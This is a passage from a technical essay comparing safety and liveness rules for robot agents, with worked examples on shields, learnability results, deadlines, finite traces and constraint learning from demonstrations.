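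A template replaces a goal such as "place the plate eventually" with a rule about repeated behaviour, such as "don't keep walking past the plate cupboard without opening it". The shield can check this rule by counting what has already happened. Any behaviour that follows the template reaches the goal, provided the run starts where the goal is attainable.

The shield then changes the probabilities with which the agent's trained policy chooses its actions. Let μ(a) be the original probability of action a, and let γ be a number called the enforcement parameter. The new weights are

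> 0, if a is unsafe
>
> μ(a) − γ · (the number of times the agent has taken a), if a is co-live
>
> μ(a) + γ · (the number of missed opportunities since the agent last took an action from the group), if a is in a live group

and μ(a) for every other action. The shield turns negative weights into zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is no higher than a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

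Suppose a robot at the sideboard polishes glasses with probability 0.9 and fetches the plate with probability 0.1. Only fetching belongs to a live group, and γ is 0.1. After five visits without fetching the plate, fetching has a weight of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and polishing still has 0.9, so the robot fetches the plate with probability 0.4. The chance that nine visits pass with no plate is 39% without the shield and about 2% with it. If θ is 0.05, the shield removes polishing altogether after 170 missed opportunities, so bad luck cannot postpone the plate forever.

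Anand and colleagues prove that this procedure always follows the template. They also prove that if the goal is attainable from every state, suitable settings of γ and θ keep the agent's discounted reward within any chosen distance of what it would have earned without the shield. An operator can change γ during the run. The 2025 version of *Follow the STARs* gives the example of a robot that mostly does its work but must go urgently to its charging station when its battery runs low.

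They tested the method on FactoryBot, a simulated robot on a grid. The robot had been trained to collect rewards in one region, and the shield had to make it keep visiting another, the goal region. On 383 random grids, with 100,000 steps on each, a higher γ led to more goal visits and less reward. Both effects were stronger when the two regions were far apart. The researchers also tried adding randomness to every choice. In theory, a little is enough to make the robot keep returning to the goal region, but its visits stayed rare however much they added.

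In another experiment, Anand and colleagues compared a safety shield with one that also pursues a goal. They trained a simulated lunar lander to touch down safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at random.

| Shield | Landings on the pad, out of 200 flights | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only (no leaving the area, no landing off the pad) | 31% | 8,082 |
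| Safety and goal (STARs) | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield prohibited landing anywhere except on the pad, but the lander still missed the pad in most flights. Prohibiting the alternatives to a goal is a poor substitute for pursuing it, so an agent that follows the split needs a competent planner as well as a shield. The 87% is an experimental result without a proof, because the shield used only a crude grid of the lander's position and ignored the rest of its motion. The proof holds for environments with a known, finite map, where the computation is also feasible. It took about an hour for a cooking game with 2.2 million states. Designers who enforce only the safety rules in such environments therefore do so by choice, not because of a technical limit.

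### What an agent can undo

A better reason is that nothing an agent does later can undo a safety violation, while it can still meet a goal it has neglected so far. This matters if the agent may learn more about the rules during the task. Suppose that half the time, somebody notices the robot's mistake and tells it before dinner. If the robot left out a fork that the meal needed, it can still fetch the fork, so the chance of an incomplete table falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If it passed a vase it should have avoided, the correction comes too late, and the chance of that mistake stays at 0.3.

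But a deadline turns a goal into a safety rule. If the fork isn't in place when dinner starts at eight, that failure can't be undone, just as a trip past the vase can't. "The fork is in place within 500 steps" has a bad prefix, which is any 500 steps without the fork in place.

A goal can also become impossible well before the deadline. For example, a cook who fries their only egg can no longer boil it.

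A safety violation is also final only within its trace, and that depends on where one trace ends and the next begins. If each evening counts as a new trace, a robot that passed the vase or failed to bring the fork on Monday still made a mistake that evening, but it can stay away from the vase and bring the fork on Tuesday.

A safety violation is final as soon as it happens, but a neglected goal can still be met until the time or the means run out. The more likely someone is to correct the agent before then, the stronger the case for enforcing only the safety rules strictly. If a robot works alone until the guests sit down, nobody will correct it in time, so the choice depends only on which final mistake is worse.

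### How rules combine

An agent with many candidate rules has to combine them. Safety rules seem to have an advantage here because combining them gives another safety rule, while goals that are achievable individually may be impossible together. Let a stand for "the lamp is on". F G a requires the lamp to eventually stay on forever, and F G ¬a requires it to eventually stay off forever. Both are liveness properties, but no infinite run satisfies both. An agent that had to achieve every candidate goal could therefore face an impossible task.

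Safety rules can be just as incompatible. G a and G ¬a contradict each other at the first step, so no behaviour satisfies both, although their conjunction is still formally a safety rule. Schneider similarly warns that monitors stricter than necessary still enforce the intended policy but, in the extreme case, permit no runs.

The lamp example also exaggerates the problem with goals, because nobody can ever finish keeping a lamp on for good. F p and F b, by contrast, are goals that an agent can complete. Both are liveness properties that are also co-safe. Any finite beginning of a trace can be extended by finitely many steps so that the plate gets into place, and then extended again so that the bowl does too, while the plate's goal stays fulfilled. The same reasoning works for any finite list of such goals, so they never conflict at the level of traces, whereas prohibitions sometimes do.

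Conflicts between completable goals come from the environment, as with the single egg, and some environments have few of them. Anand and colleagues describe a common assumption in robotics that a robot can reach every goal from every safe position, because it can usually retrace its path. Under this assumption, adding a goal never shrinks the region from which the robot can succeed, but adding a prohibition can. Their incremental tests therefore add only goals while the robot is running.

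The remaining argument is that one fallback behaviour often satisfies all the candidate prohibitions, whereas no single behaviour achieves every candidate goal. A robot that stands still obeys every prohibition that concerns only its own actions, however many have been inferred. Standing still fails for safety rules about the state of the world, such as "the water glass is never empty", because the guests keep drinking.

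In the vase case, the prohibitions of candidates A, B and C are compatible with one another, and so are their goals, but B's prohibition conflicts with C's goal. No behaviour satisfies both, so the designer has to decide which one to relax.

### What an agent can learn by trial and error

The remaining argument is that an agent in an unfamiliar environment might learn to obey prohibitions more reliably than it learns to reach goals, because every violation of a safety rule shows after finitely many steps. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) settled what such an agent can guarantee when it knows the formula but not how the environment responds to its actions.

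They use a standard criterion, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an allowed failure rate δ. After a finite number of trials, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment, and the method must work in every environment.

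Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an LTL formula in this sense if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, after some fixed number of steps, every trace has satisfied or violated it for good. "The plate is in place within 500 steps" and "stay away from the vase for 500 steps" are finitary, but F p and G ¬v are not.

A small example contains the main idea of the proof. A robot can repeat either of two actions. One of them has a probability p, at each attempt, of taking the robot to the plate. The other has the same probability of taking it into the vase. Otherwise nothing happens, and once the robot has reached the plate or the vase it stays there. The robot doesn't know which action is which, and until it has seen one of them have an effect, it can only guess. The proof gives a minimum for the number of trials N:

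> N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 161 trials if p is 0.01, and more than 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since the robot doesn't know p, and p may be arbitrarily small, no number of trials can give a guarantee. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms in this environment, the number of trials needed for reliable results rose steeply as p fell.

The example works for both F h, "eventually reach the plate", and G ¬q, "never hit the vase". In both cases the best policy is to keep taking the harmless action, and the robot has to know which action that is. Yang and colleagues make this point, and their theorem rules out G a as well as F a. The form of a safety rule therefore gives a learner no advantage. Learning a prohibition may even be worse in practice, because an agent that learns only by trial and error has to try unsafe actions to discover that they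 are unsafe. The theorem doesn't account for this harm, since it assumes the agent can start again after every disaster.

(Several published algorithms do learn from LTL formulas. *On the (In)Tractability* and its follow-up, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), explain that they optimise relaxed versions, which match the original formula only in a limit that no actual setting reaches. If the relaxed version discounts later events, it suits goals better than prohibitions. A plate that arrives late is worth a little less, which is reasonable, but hitting the vase late in the evening also counts as less serious than hitting it early.)

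The theorem doesn't apply to shields because the designer supplies a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Yang and colleagues list prior knowledge of the environment as one way to recover a guarantee. In the example, a map of where each action can lead is enough. The robot avoids the action that can lead to the vase, so it never hits the vase, whatever the value of p. The map also shows which action can lead to the plate, and the robot reaches the plate with probability 1 if it keeps repeating that action. STARs use this kind of map and don't need the probabilities.

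The map still gives a stronger guarantee for the prohibition than for the goal. It guarantees that the robot will not hit the vase at any step of any run, but only that the plate will eventually arrive. If p = 0.0001, the chance that the plate arrives within 500 steps is below 5%. A designer who wants to promise that the table will be laid by eight o'clock also has to know p.

Mistakes in the map also affect prohibitions and goals differently. For a prohibition, the map only has to be conservative, so an imaginary slippery patch makes the shield more restrictive but not wrong. An imaginary route to the plate is dangerous for a goal, because the robot may rely on it. A shield built from an inexact model would therefore have to overestimate what can go wrong and underestimate the progress the agent can count on. Anand and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

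The most solid reason for the split is practical. With a rough but cautious model, a designer can often promise that a robot will break none of the enforced rules, but can rarely offer more than a probability that it will finish the task. It therefore makes sense to treat the prohibitions as constraints and the goals as something to maximise. The case is stronger if the robot can always stand still and somebody is likely to correct it before the deadline. If neither is true and the designer has a reliable model of the robot's progress, it is about as easy to enforce the goals and maximise compliance with the prohibitions. The designer then has to choose between the two policies by comparing how bad it would be to break a prohibition with how bad it would be to leave the task unfinished.

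## Does the formal line between safety and liveness match the line between harm and delay?

Treating safety rules more strictly than goals makes sense only if breaking a prohibition is usually worse than leaving a goal unmet. The formal definitions can't establish that, because they sort rules by whether a finite stretch of behaviour can show a violation, and a violation can show immediately without mattering to anybody. Some household safety rules matter a lot when broken and others matter little, and the same is true of household liveness rules.

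| | Little harm if the robot breaks it | Great harm if the robot breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Never use the blue cup | Never run the microwave with metal inside |
| Liveness goal | Eventually put out the fork | Eventually turn off the stove |

The split works well for the microwave and the fork, but it puts the cup ahead of the stove when the stove matters more. Suppose the robot takes "use" to include any touch, and the cup stands in front of the stove's knob. If a candidate with probability 0.01 contains the cup rule and belongs to the strict set, the robot leaves the stove burning, because no gain in expected completion can justify touching the cup.

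People who write safety rules for household robots often ignore the formal line between safety and liveness. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests robots controlled by language models against safety constraints that include G(on → F off), which says that whenever the oven is on, it must eventually go off. Formally this is a liveness property, since the oven could always go off at the next step. *SafeMind* (2025), another benchmark for such robots, includes "turn off the stove within 2 steps" among its safety constraints, and this rule is also a safety property in the formal sense.

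A defender of the formal line could reply that the harm is the fire, not the lit stove, and that "never let the house catch fire" is a safety rule. A shield enforcing that rule would make the robot turn the stove off in time, much as the water tank's shield closes the valve early. But the robot would need a fact that stands for "fire" and a model of how long a stove can burn safely. Demonstrations don't supply either, because they show people turning stoves off but don't show fires. The shield would forbid cooking if the designer cautiously assumed that a fire could start at any moment while the stove is on.

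### What a deadline changes

Like the fork's 500-step limit, "the stove is off within ten steps" is a safety rule. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) argues that safety is usually what matters, because people rarely want a result "eventually". They want it within, say, two seconds, and a program has broken that rule once two seconds pass without a result. *From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unspecified k. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule because time moves on by itself, and defines safety and liveness relative to conditions such as the progress of time.

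Adding a deadline therefore turns an expected goal into a strict rule. This gives the stove the right priority, but it has several drawbacks.

An agent that enforces every candidate rule has to obey the shortest deadline. Suppose three candidate rules require the stove to be turned off within 5, 10 and 20 steps, with probabilities 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35 respectively. Any trace that meets the 5-step limit also meets the others, so enforcing all three rules means enforcing the 5-step limit, even though that limit is probably wrong.

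Standing still also stops being a safe fallback, because it breaks every deadline that requires the robot to act.

Several deadlines may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose a robot is holding the milk, with the stove six steps to its left and the fridge six steps to its right. One candidate requires the stove to be off within ten steps, and another requires the milk to be in the fridge within ten steps. Either is easy alone, but doing both takes 6 + 12 = 18 steps. In general, write d(x, y) for the number of steps the robot needs, at worst, to get from x to y and finish the job there. Goals with deadlines k₁, …, kₘ are compatible from a starting point s only if the robot can take them in some order g₁, …, gₘ such that, for every j,

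> d(s, g₁) + d(g₁, g₂) + … + d(gⱼ₋₁, gⱼ) ≤ kⱼ.

The robot would do one job after the other and satisfy both candidate rules if there were no deadlines, but it starts outside the winning region if both deadlines are in the strict set.

Zhan and colleagues' list includes a milder case. One template requires a saucepan to be on the stove one step after the stove comes on, and another requires the same of a coffee pot. A robot that moves one object per step can obey both templates only if at least one of the two objects is already on the stove when the robot turns it on.

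Finally, chance can make a deadline impossible to guarantee. Suppose the stove's knob sticks one time in ten. A robot that keeps trying will turn the stove off with probability 1, so the goal causes no difficulty without a deadline. If the deadline leaves time for only four attempts, the robot fails with probability 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A shield that tolerates no risk must forbid turning the stove on. A designer who accepts the small risk needs one of the compromise shields that Heck and colleagues describe.

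*ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agents based on language models, includes a time limit in its rule. In its example, the agent must never be out of the kitchen for a time T or longer while the stove is on. This is an ordinary "always" rule over three facts, one of which is that the time limit has been reached. However, it allows the agent to stay in the kitchen forever with the stove on. The monitor is also not strict. In the example, it prompts the agent to change course only when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below 0.7.

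### Rules that fall on both sides

The plain goal F off is a poor version of the stove rule, because it is already fulfilled before anyone starts cooking, when the stove is still off. G(on → F off) is better. It is a response rule, a common type with the general form G(request → F answer).

A finite trace can't violate a response rule, since the answer may still come, or fulfil it for good, since there may be another request. The rule's safety part prohibits nothing, so the split treats the whole rule as an expected goal. But this goal is never complete, so simply giving a reward on completion doesn't work. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only candidates that combine a safe formula with a co-safe one, which excludes response rules. With a deadline, the rule becomes G(request → F≤k answer), where F≤k means "within k steps". It is then entirely a safety rule, and the agent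 must meet the deadline for every request.

Until rules have a part on each side, and the serious part can be either one. Zhan and colleagues require an unplugged appliance to be off until someone plugs it in again:

> G(unplugged → (off U plugged in))

The safety part keeps the appliance off while it is unplugged. The goal part requires someone to plug it back in, which hardly matters for safety. Separating the two parts works better here than enforcing the whole formula because it is on a list of safety constraints.

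Suppose a care robot must not leave a patient who has fallen until it has called a nurse. The safety part forbids leaving without a call, and the goal part requires the call. A robot that stays with the patient all night without calling anyone obeys the safety part, but the patient gets no help. A designer can split the formula correctly and still not know which part is dangerous to neglect.

### What happens when episodes end

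Robots usually work in episodes that end, so many researchers interpret the same formulas over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) shows that the resulting logic, LTLf, can express less than it seems to. For example, G F off means "off again and again" on an endless trace, but on a finite one it only means the stove is off at the last step. The response rule G(on → F off) then means the same thing, so a robot may leave the stove burning for hours and still comply by turning it off just before the episode ends. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) describes the last time point as a deadline.

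If the designer knows that an episode lasts exactly N steps, "eventually" means "within N steps", and a finite trace can show that any goal has failed. By the formal definition, every rule is then a safety rule. This would defeat the purpose of separating safety from liveness, because the agent would have to satisfy every candidate rule completely and would have nothing left to maximise. In the example of the table with the vase, no behaviour could satisfy all the candidates. The designer therefore has to split the rules into safety and liveness parts over endless traces before applying them to episodes.

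If the episode can end at any time, someone has to decide how to treat obligations that are still open when it ends. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) compares two seven-step recordings of a system that must grant every request. In both, a request comes at step 1 and the system grants it at step 3. In one recording, a second request comes at step 4 and is still open at the end. In the other, the system grants the second request at step 6, and a third comes at step 7, the last step.

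Under the strict reading, both recordings violate the rule because a request is still open at the end. A three-valued reading returns "unknown" for both, since either system might have granted the request later. Bartocci and colleagues instead compare how long the open request has waited with earlier waits. The system previously took two steps to grant a request, so a request that has waited three steps looks like a failure, but one that has just arrived doesn't. This agrees with common sense, but the verdict is a prediction based on a deadline that the method infers from past behaviour.

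Zhan and colleagues use the strict reading, under which "eventually" and "until" fail if the trace ends too soon, so their procedure would flag a robot that leaves a toaster unplugged and switched off because nobody has plugged it back in. They also print a prompt for a cooking task that must end with the oven on, along with the rule that an oven that is on must eventually be turned off. No plan can satisfy both on a finite trace if they are read literally. On an endless trace, the robot could finish the task and turn the oven off afterwards.

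*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) connects finite and infinite traces by specifying how many of a run's finite beginnings must satisfy a condition, such as "the stove is off at the last step".

| Beginnings that must satisfy the condition | What this requires of the stove | Formal class |
|---|---|---|
| All | Never on | Safety |
| At least one | Off at some step | Guarantee (co-safe) |
| Infinitely many | Off again and again | Recurrence |
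| All but finitely many | Eventually off for good | Persistence |

The only version on the strict side forbids cooking, and the others allow the stove to stay on for any finite time. A more useful condition is "the stove has not been on for ten steps in a row". Requiring every beginning to satisfy it gives a safety rule that permits cooking but limits how long the stove stays on. The formal class depends on the wording of the condition and the number of beginnings that must meet it, and neither measures harm.

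### Classing rules by stakes, or adding weights

One fix is to enforce a rule strictly if breaking it would do serious harm, whatever its form. The stove rule would then be strict, and the cup rule would become a preference.

Demonstrations seldom show how much harm breaking a rule would do. If thirty people all put the plate down before the bowl and all turn off the stove, the recordings support both habits equally. Telling which one matters requires knowing that a stove left on can start a fire. Shah and colleagues' usual score doesn't include this knowledge. It adds 1 for each candidate rule that a run satisfies and subtracts 1 for each that it fails, weighted only by the rule's probability.

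The information has to come from elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues use a database in which objects have tags such as "dangerous appliance" or "liquid". One expert assigned the tags, another checked them, and four experts wrote rule templates that apply to any object with a given tag. The *SafeMind* agent retrieves warnings that include consequences, for example that water can short-circuit and damage electronic devices. These sources can serve many households but have gaps. Zhan and colleagues' scenes cover 75 of the 115 objects in one simulated home environment, and a robot that relied on tags would treat an untagged object as harmless.

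A language model would be a cheaper source but may not be reliable. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge recorded runs, it labelled 95% of safe runs correctly, but in nearly 83% of unsafe runs it either missed the danger or identified the wrong one. This is only indirect evidence, because they asked it to find violations rather than rate how serious a rule is.

Classifying rules by stakes also weakens the guarantee. With a reliable map, the shields of Anand and colleagues can ensure that the robot turns the stove off at some point, but not that it does so before a fire starts. To ensure that, the designer has to choose a deadline and accept the drawbacks described above. The bound on violations then covers only the rules labelled serious, and it must include another term for the chance that someone has labelled a serious rule as trivial.

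The other repair keeps the formal line and gives each goal a weight for the harm of missing it. With hⱼ as the weight of goal j, the agent would maximise

> Σᵢ wᵢ · Σⱼ hⱼ · Pr(the robot meets goal j of candidate i)

within the same strict limits as before. The weights have to apply to individual goals. If a weight applied to a whole candidate, a robot that had already missed the fork would get no credit under that candidate for turning off the stove.

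This leaves the shield and its guarantee unchanged, and a wrong weight can't make the robot break an enforced rule. A robot with time for only one of the two jobs would turn off the stove and leave the fork. But if the blue cup blocks the knob, it will still leave the stove on, however large the stove's weight.

The weights don't make the robot hurry either. Turning the stove off earns the same reward after a minute as after ten hours, unless the designer also penalizes delay. An agent can try to keep the penalty low, but a monitor may never be able to confirm that it has. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), which extends the two classes to numerical properties, shows that no finite observation can rule out a longer wait later. Finite observation may also fail to set an upper or lower limit on the average wait.

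The formal line has another drawback when the rules come from written instructions. Zhan and colleagues asked language models to translate safety requirements into formulas. GPT-5 correctly translated 99% of the ordering rules, which include "eventually turn it off", but only 37% of the rules about states that must never occur. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly translated 97% of the ordering rules and 74% of the rules about forbidden states. Strict enforcement would therefore apply to many of the rules that the models translate worst.

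Combining the repairs seems better than using either alone. Someone who knows how long a stove can burn safely sets deadlines for the few dangerous goals, and someone marks the clearly trivial prohibitions so that the agent can treat them as preferences. Every other rule is still classified by its form. If a trivial prohibition is left unmarked, the agent at worst fails to complete some tasks. A dangerous goal left without a deadline is still a serious risk, because the agent will abandon it rather than break any strict prohibition.

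## How many mistaken safety rules survive the demonstrations?

An agent that follows the split obeys every false prohibition still on its list. If "never pass the vase" is a false rule but remains a candidate, the robot leaves the fork in the drawer and gains no safety by it. When people accept a demonstrated run, they show that they allow everything in it, so the run can rule out a prohibition only by breaking it. If all the demonstrators share a habit, no run breaks the rule that describes the habit, and the rule remains a candidate however many dinners the robot watches.

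### Counting the survivors

Suppose people may place the eight pieces of the table-setting recordings in any order. Each of the 28 pairs yields two possible rules, such as "fork before spoon" and "spoon before fork", so there are 56 false ordering rules. Suppose also that the learner drops a rule the first time an accepted demonstration breaks it. If people choose a new random order every time, each rule has an even chance of surviving each demonstration. The expected number of false rules left after n demonstrations is then

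> 56 × 2⁻ⁿ,

which is 1.75 after five demonstrations and about 0.05 after ten.

A simulation by Shah and colleagues is consistent with the formula. Their simulated agent had to visit five places in any order, which makes 20 false ordering rules possible. For these, the formula gives an expected 0.02 survivors after ten random demonstrations. With ten or more demonstrations, the true rule was the most probable candidate under both priors they tried, although some other candidates still contained unnecessary ordering rules.

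People are less random than that. Suppose each pair has a usual order, which people follow 90% of the time, independently from one demonstration to the next. The expected number of survivors becomes

> 28 × (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ).

| Demonstrations | Random orders | Usual order 90% of the time | Usual order 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 16.5 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 25.3 |
| 30 | practically 0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |
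| 71 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 13.7 |

The number of surviving rules can be far from these averages. Suppose a household lays the table in one fixed sequence on nine evenings out of ten and in exactly the reverse sequence on the tenth. Every pair then follows its usual order 90% of the time, so an average of 1.2 rules survive thirty demonstrations. But a single reversed evening removes all 28 rules, so either none survive, with probability 0.96, or all of them do, with probability 0.04.

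The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but Shah and colleagues' 71 recordings came from only six participants. If each participant had chosen a random order once and then kept to it, the recordings would have counted as only six independent demonstrations, and about 0.9 false rules would have survived. If each participant had instead settled on the usual order of each pair with probability 0.9, about 15 would have survived. When people repeat the same order, recording more people therefore eliminates more false rules than recording the same people more often.

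A meal tests an ordering rule only if it calls for both pieces. If each pair appears together at half of the meals, a random order breaks a given rule only one time in four. About 13 false rules then survive five demonstrations, instead of 1.75.

False prohibitions about places can last even longer, because demonstrators may have no reason to go there. If they pass the vase in 2% of their runs, it takes 149 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

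Deliberate variation is much more efficient. If one person lays the table in some order and then in the reverse order, each of the 56 rules fails in one of the two runs. A similar approach works when some rules are real. Suppose the large plate must precede the small plate, which must precede the bowl. One demonstrator can place these three in order and then the other five pieces. Another can place the five first, in reverse order, and then the three in their required order. Both runs obey the real rules, and together they break every false one.

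### The preference for stricter rules

The learner in this calculation drops a rule after a single violation, which is risky if demonstrators make mistakes. If people accidentally break a true rule in 1% of their runs, there is a 26% chance that at least one of thirty demonstrations will break it, causing the learner to drop the rule. Shah and colleagues' method tolerates mistakes better, since one violation cancels only about four compliant runs.

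That tolerance also lets habits pass as rules. If the four-to-one rate applies to a single ordering rule, the rule is still favoured as long as people break it in fewer than one run in five. With the 90% habits, about 26 of the 28 false rules would then survive thirty demonstrations, instead of 1.2. More recordings wouldn't help, because the share of violations settles at one in ten. Similarly, in the real recordings, the four runs that broke "fork before spoon" were about 6% of the total, and with one of the two priors the most probable formula still contained the rule. With the other prior, the correct formula was always among the top five.

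Each compliant run adds support for a rule because of the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from Tenenbaum's 2000 work. Suppose a demonstrator picks at random from all the acceptable runs. Eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 orders, and a single ordering rule allows 20,160 of them. If the rule is real, each allowed order is twice as likely as it would be without the rule, so every run that obeys the rule doubles the odds that it is real.

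Counting clauses gives the same factor of two for a single rule, but it gives too large a factor when rules overlap. The sequence "large plate, small plate, bowl" takes three clauses, which give a factor of 8 per demonstration. The factor should be 6, because one in six orders satisfies the sequence. A fixed sequence of all eight pieces takes 28 clauses, which give a factor of about 268 million per demonstration. That factor should be only 40,320, the number of possible orders.

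The assumption of random choice causes a larger error. Someone who puts the fork down first out of habit does so whether or not a rule requires it. Suppose people put the fork first 90% of the time without a rule and always do when there is one. A run with the fork first is then only 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely with the rule as without it. Thirty such runs in a row favour the rule by about 24 to one, whereas the size principle gives a billion to one. If people follow the habit every time, the ratio is 1 and the demonstrations give no evidence either way.

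Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood without this preference, which gives every formula the same credit for a run that satisfies it. They tested both versions on a simulated agent that had to visit four places in a fixed order. The neutral version put more weight on simple formulas that explained little, while the version that counts clauses came closer to the full rule. The preference helped there because the order really was a rule, but an agent that merely liked visiting the places in that order would have produced the same recordings.

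The preference distorts the probabilities, and it also affects which formulas are available for the split. The list of candidates comes from 10,000 samples, so a formula with odds of a billion to one against it will almost certainly be missing. A shared habit can therefore end up as a rule in every formula on the list. A designer who tries to make the robot less cautious by leaving improbable candidates out of the strict set won't get rid of such a rule, because the most probable candidates contain it too.

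### What rejected examples add

In the supervised version of the method, when the teacher rejects a run, any formula that would have accepted it becomes much less likely. For example, if the teacher rejects a run that places the bowl first, formulas with no rule about the bowl lose most of their probability.

Rejected runs do almost nothing against false prohibitions, however. A formula with an extra prohibition rejects everything that the formula without it rejects, and possibly more, so an unacceptable run can't expose the extra clause as a mistake. If a formula with N₁ clauses and one with N₂ clauses both reject the run, the likelihood ratio between them is

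> (1 − 2^−N₂) / (1 − 2^−N₁).

The true table-setting rule has 12 clauses: one about the centrepiece, eight about pieces to place and three about order. Adding the mistaken clause "fork before spoon" makes 13. Each rejected run then raises the odds of the shorter formula by about one part in 8,000, while each accepted run that satisfies both formulas doubles the odds of the longer one. It would take more than 5,000 rejected runs to cancel one accepted run.

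Shah and colleagues also applied the method to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, in which an expert judged whether the pilots had met each of three objectives, one of which was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The most probable formula included that limit, but it also prohibited any enemy fire at the strike aircraft and required the strike aircraft to release their weapons. The researchers explain that the formula included the weapons requirement because weapons release often accompanied success. On the exercises used to infer it, the formula scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement with the expert's verdicts. A formula can thus predict people's judgements very well and still contain requirements that nobody intended.

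Acceptable demonstrations can also provide evidence of what people must avoid, if the learner knows what they were trying to save. This is the idea behind the method of Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If a person takes the cheapest permitted route to a goal, every cheaper route must break some rule. The method divides the space into cells, samples cheaper routes that satisfy all the known constraints, and looks for a set of forbidden cells that

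> contains no cell of any demonstration, and
>
> contains at least one cell of every cheaper route.

This can separate a rule from a habit that takes no extra effort. Suppose the bowl is next to the table and the plate is across the room. A person who walks past the bowl to fetch the plate first, although taking the bowl on the way would save steps, gives evidence of an order rule. If both pieces are equally close, the order is weak evidence. However, the method needs to know what the demonstrator is trying to minimize, and a robot that counts only steps would mistake a habit that adds a few steps for a prohibition. Chou and colleagues therefore allow for demonstrators who exceed the minimum by up to a known factor. The robot then infers that a route is forbidden only if it is substantially better than the one demonstrated, not just slightly better.

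### Limits learned from people with different goals

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents another approach, CoCoRL, which doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators want. It assumes that they pursue different goals but respect the same limits. For example, some drivers at a junction want to turn left and others right, but all of them keep their distance and obey the speed limit.

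Each of these limits caps an expected cost, unlike the temporal rules discussed so far. An expected cost is the average total of some quantity over a run, with later events discounted. Without discounting, a limit of one expected visit per evening to a certain place allows ten visits on one evening in ten and none on the others, whereas "never go there" allows no visits at all.

CoCoRL describes each way of behaving by a list of averages, such as the time spent speeding and the number of close approaches to other cars. It assumes every cost is a weighted sum of these averages. If two drivers both stay within a limit, someone who flips a coin each morning and copies one of them has an expected cost between theirs, and so also stays within it. Every mixture of safe demonstrations is therefore safe. These mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest set that includes them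 all and has no dents or holes.

Suppose three drivers have averages of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), where the first number is minutes of speeding and the second is close approaches. The behaviour (2, 1) is safe, because it is an equal mixture of the second and third drivers. The behaviour (3, 1) lies outside the hull. It speeds less than the second driver and makes fewer close approaches than the third, so it may well be fine. But the demonstrations are also consistent with the limit

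> minutes of speeding + 2 × close approaches ≤ 4.

All three drivers respect this limit, and (3, 1) breaks it with a total of 5.

Every behaviour outside the hull has a limit of this kind. Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The same reasoning applies to the split. If an agent must never break a rule consistent with the evidence, it has to obey every such rule, even if it is false, and a better algorithm can't reduce this caution without additional knowledge.

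The hull grows only if people's goals push them against the limits. In the exact version of the convergence theorem, each demonstrator behaves optimally for a reward that is a weighted sum of the same averages, and later tasks draw their rewards from the same distribution as the demonstrations did. The true safe set then has a finite number of corners, and for every reward some corner is a best choice. Let V be an upper bound on the number of corners. After

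> k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

demonstrations, the probability that caution costs the agent anything on a new task is at most δ. With ten corners and δ = 0.1, this requires 459 demonstrations. (A second version of the theorem covers demonstrators who are only approximately optimal.) If everyone has the same goal, the demonstrations may all lie at one corner. That is enough to repeat the same task, but it reveals little about what else people would permit.

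Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could enter only a limited number of times on average. Over 100 random trials in each setting, CoCoRL consistently produced safe behaviour and approached the best safe result with more demonstrations. None of the three comparison methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the demonstrator is rewarded for, learned to be safe. Copying the best demonstration worked as well as CoCoRL on the original grids, including for new goals, but became unsafe when the researchers switched from grids where 20% of actions were random to grids with no randomness.

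The second test was a simulated four-way junction, with five trials in each setting. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no acceptable behaviour inside the hull, so the car stood still before the junction and earned no reward. Any behaviour the planner did find was safe. In one variant, the demonstrators only turned left or right, but the learner had to go straight on. CoCoRL still drove safely and well, while copying the demonstrators performed much worse. The inverse reinforcement learning method usually avoided crashes, but it broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

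CoCoRL's success with the new task depends on a coarse description of behaviour. A car can drive straight, for example, if its average speeds and distances are a mix of those of drivers who turned left and right. If the description records every action in every situation, a behaviour inside the hull can take an action only where some demonstrator took it. To express an order rule this way, a designer would have to add the rule's automaton to the situation, as for a shield, and set the permitted cost to zero. Adding such detail reduces how far the robot can generalise from the demonstrations.

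### Avoiding every obstacle that fits the evidence

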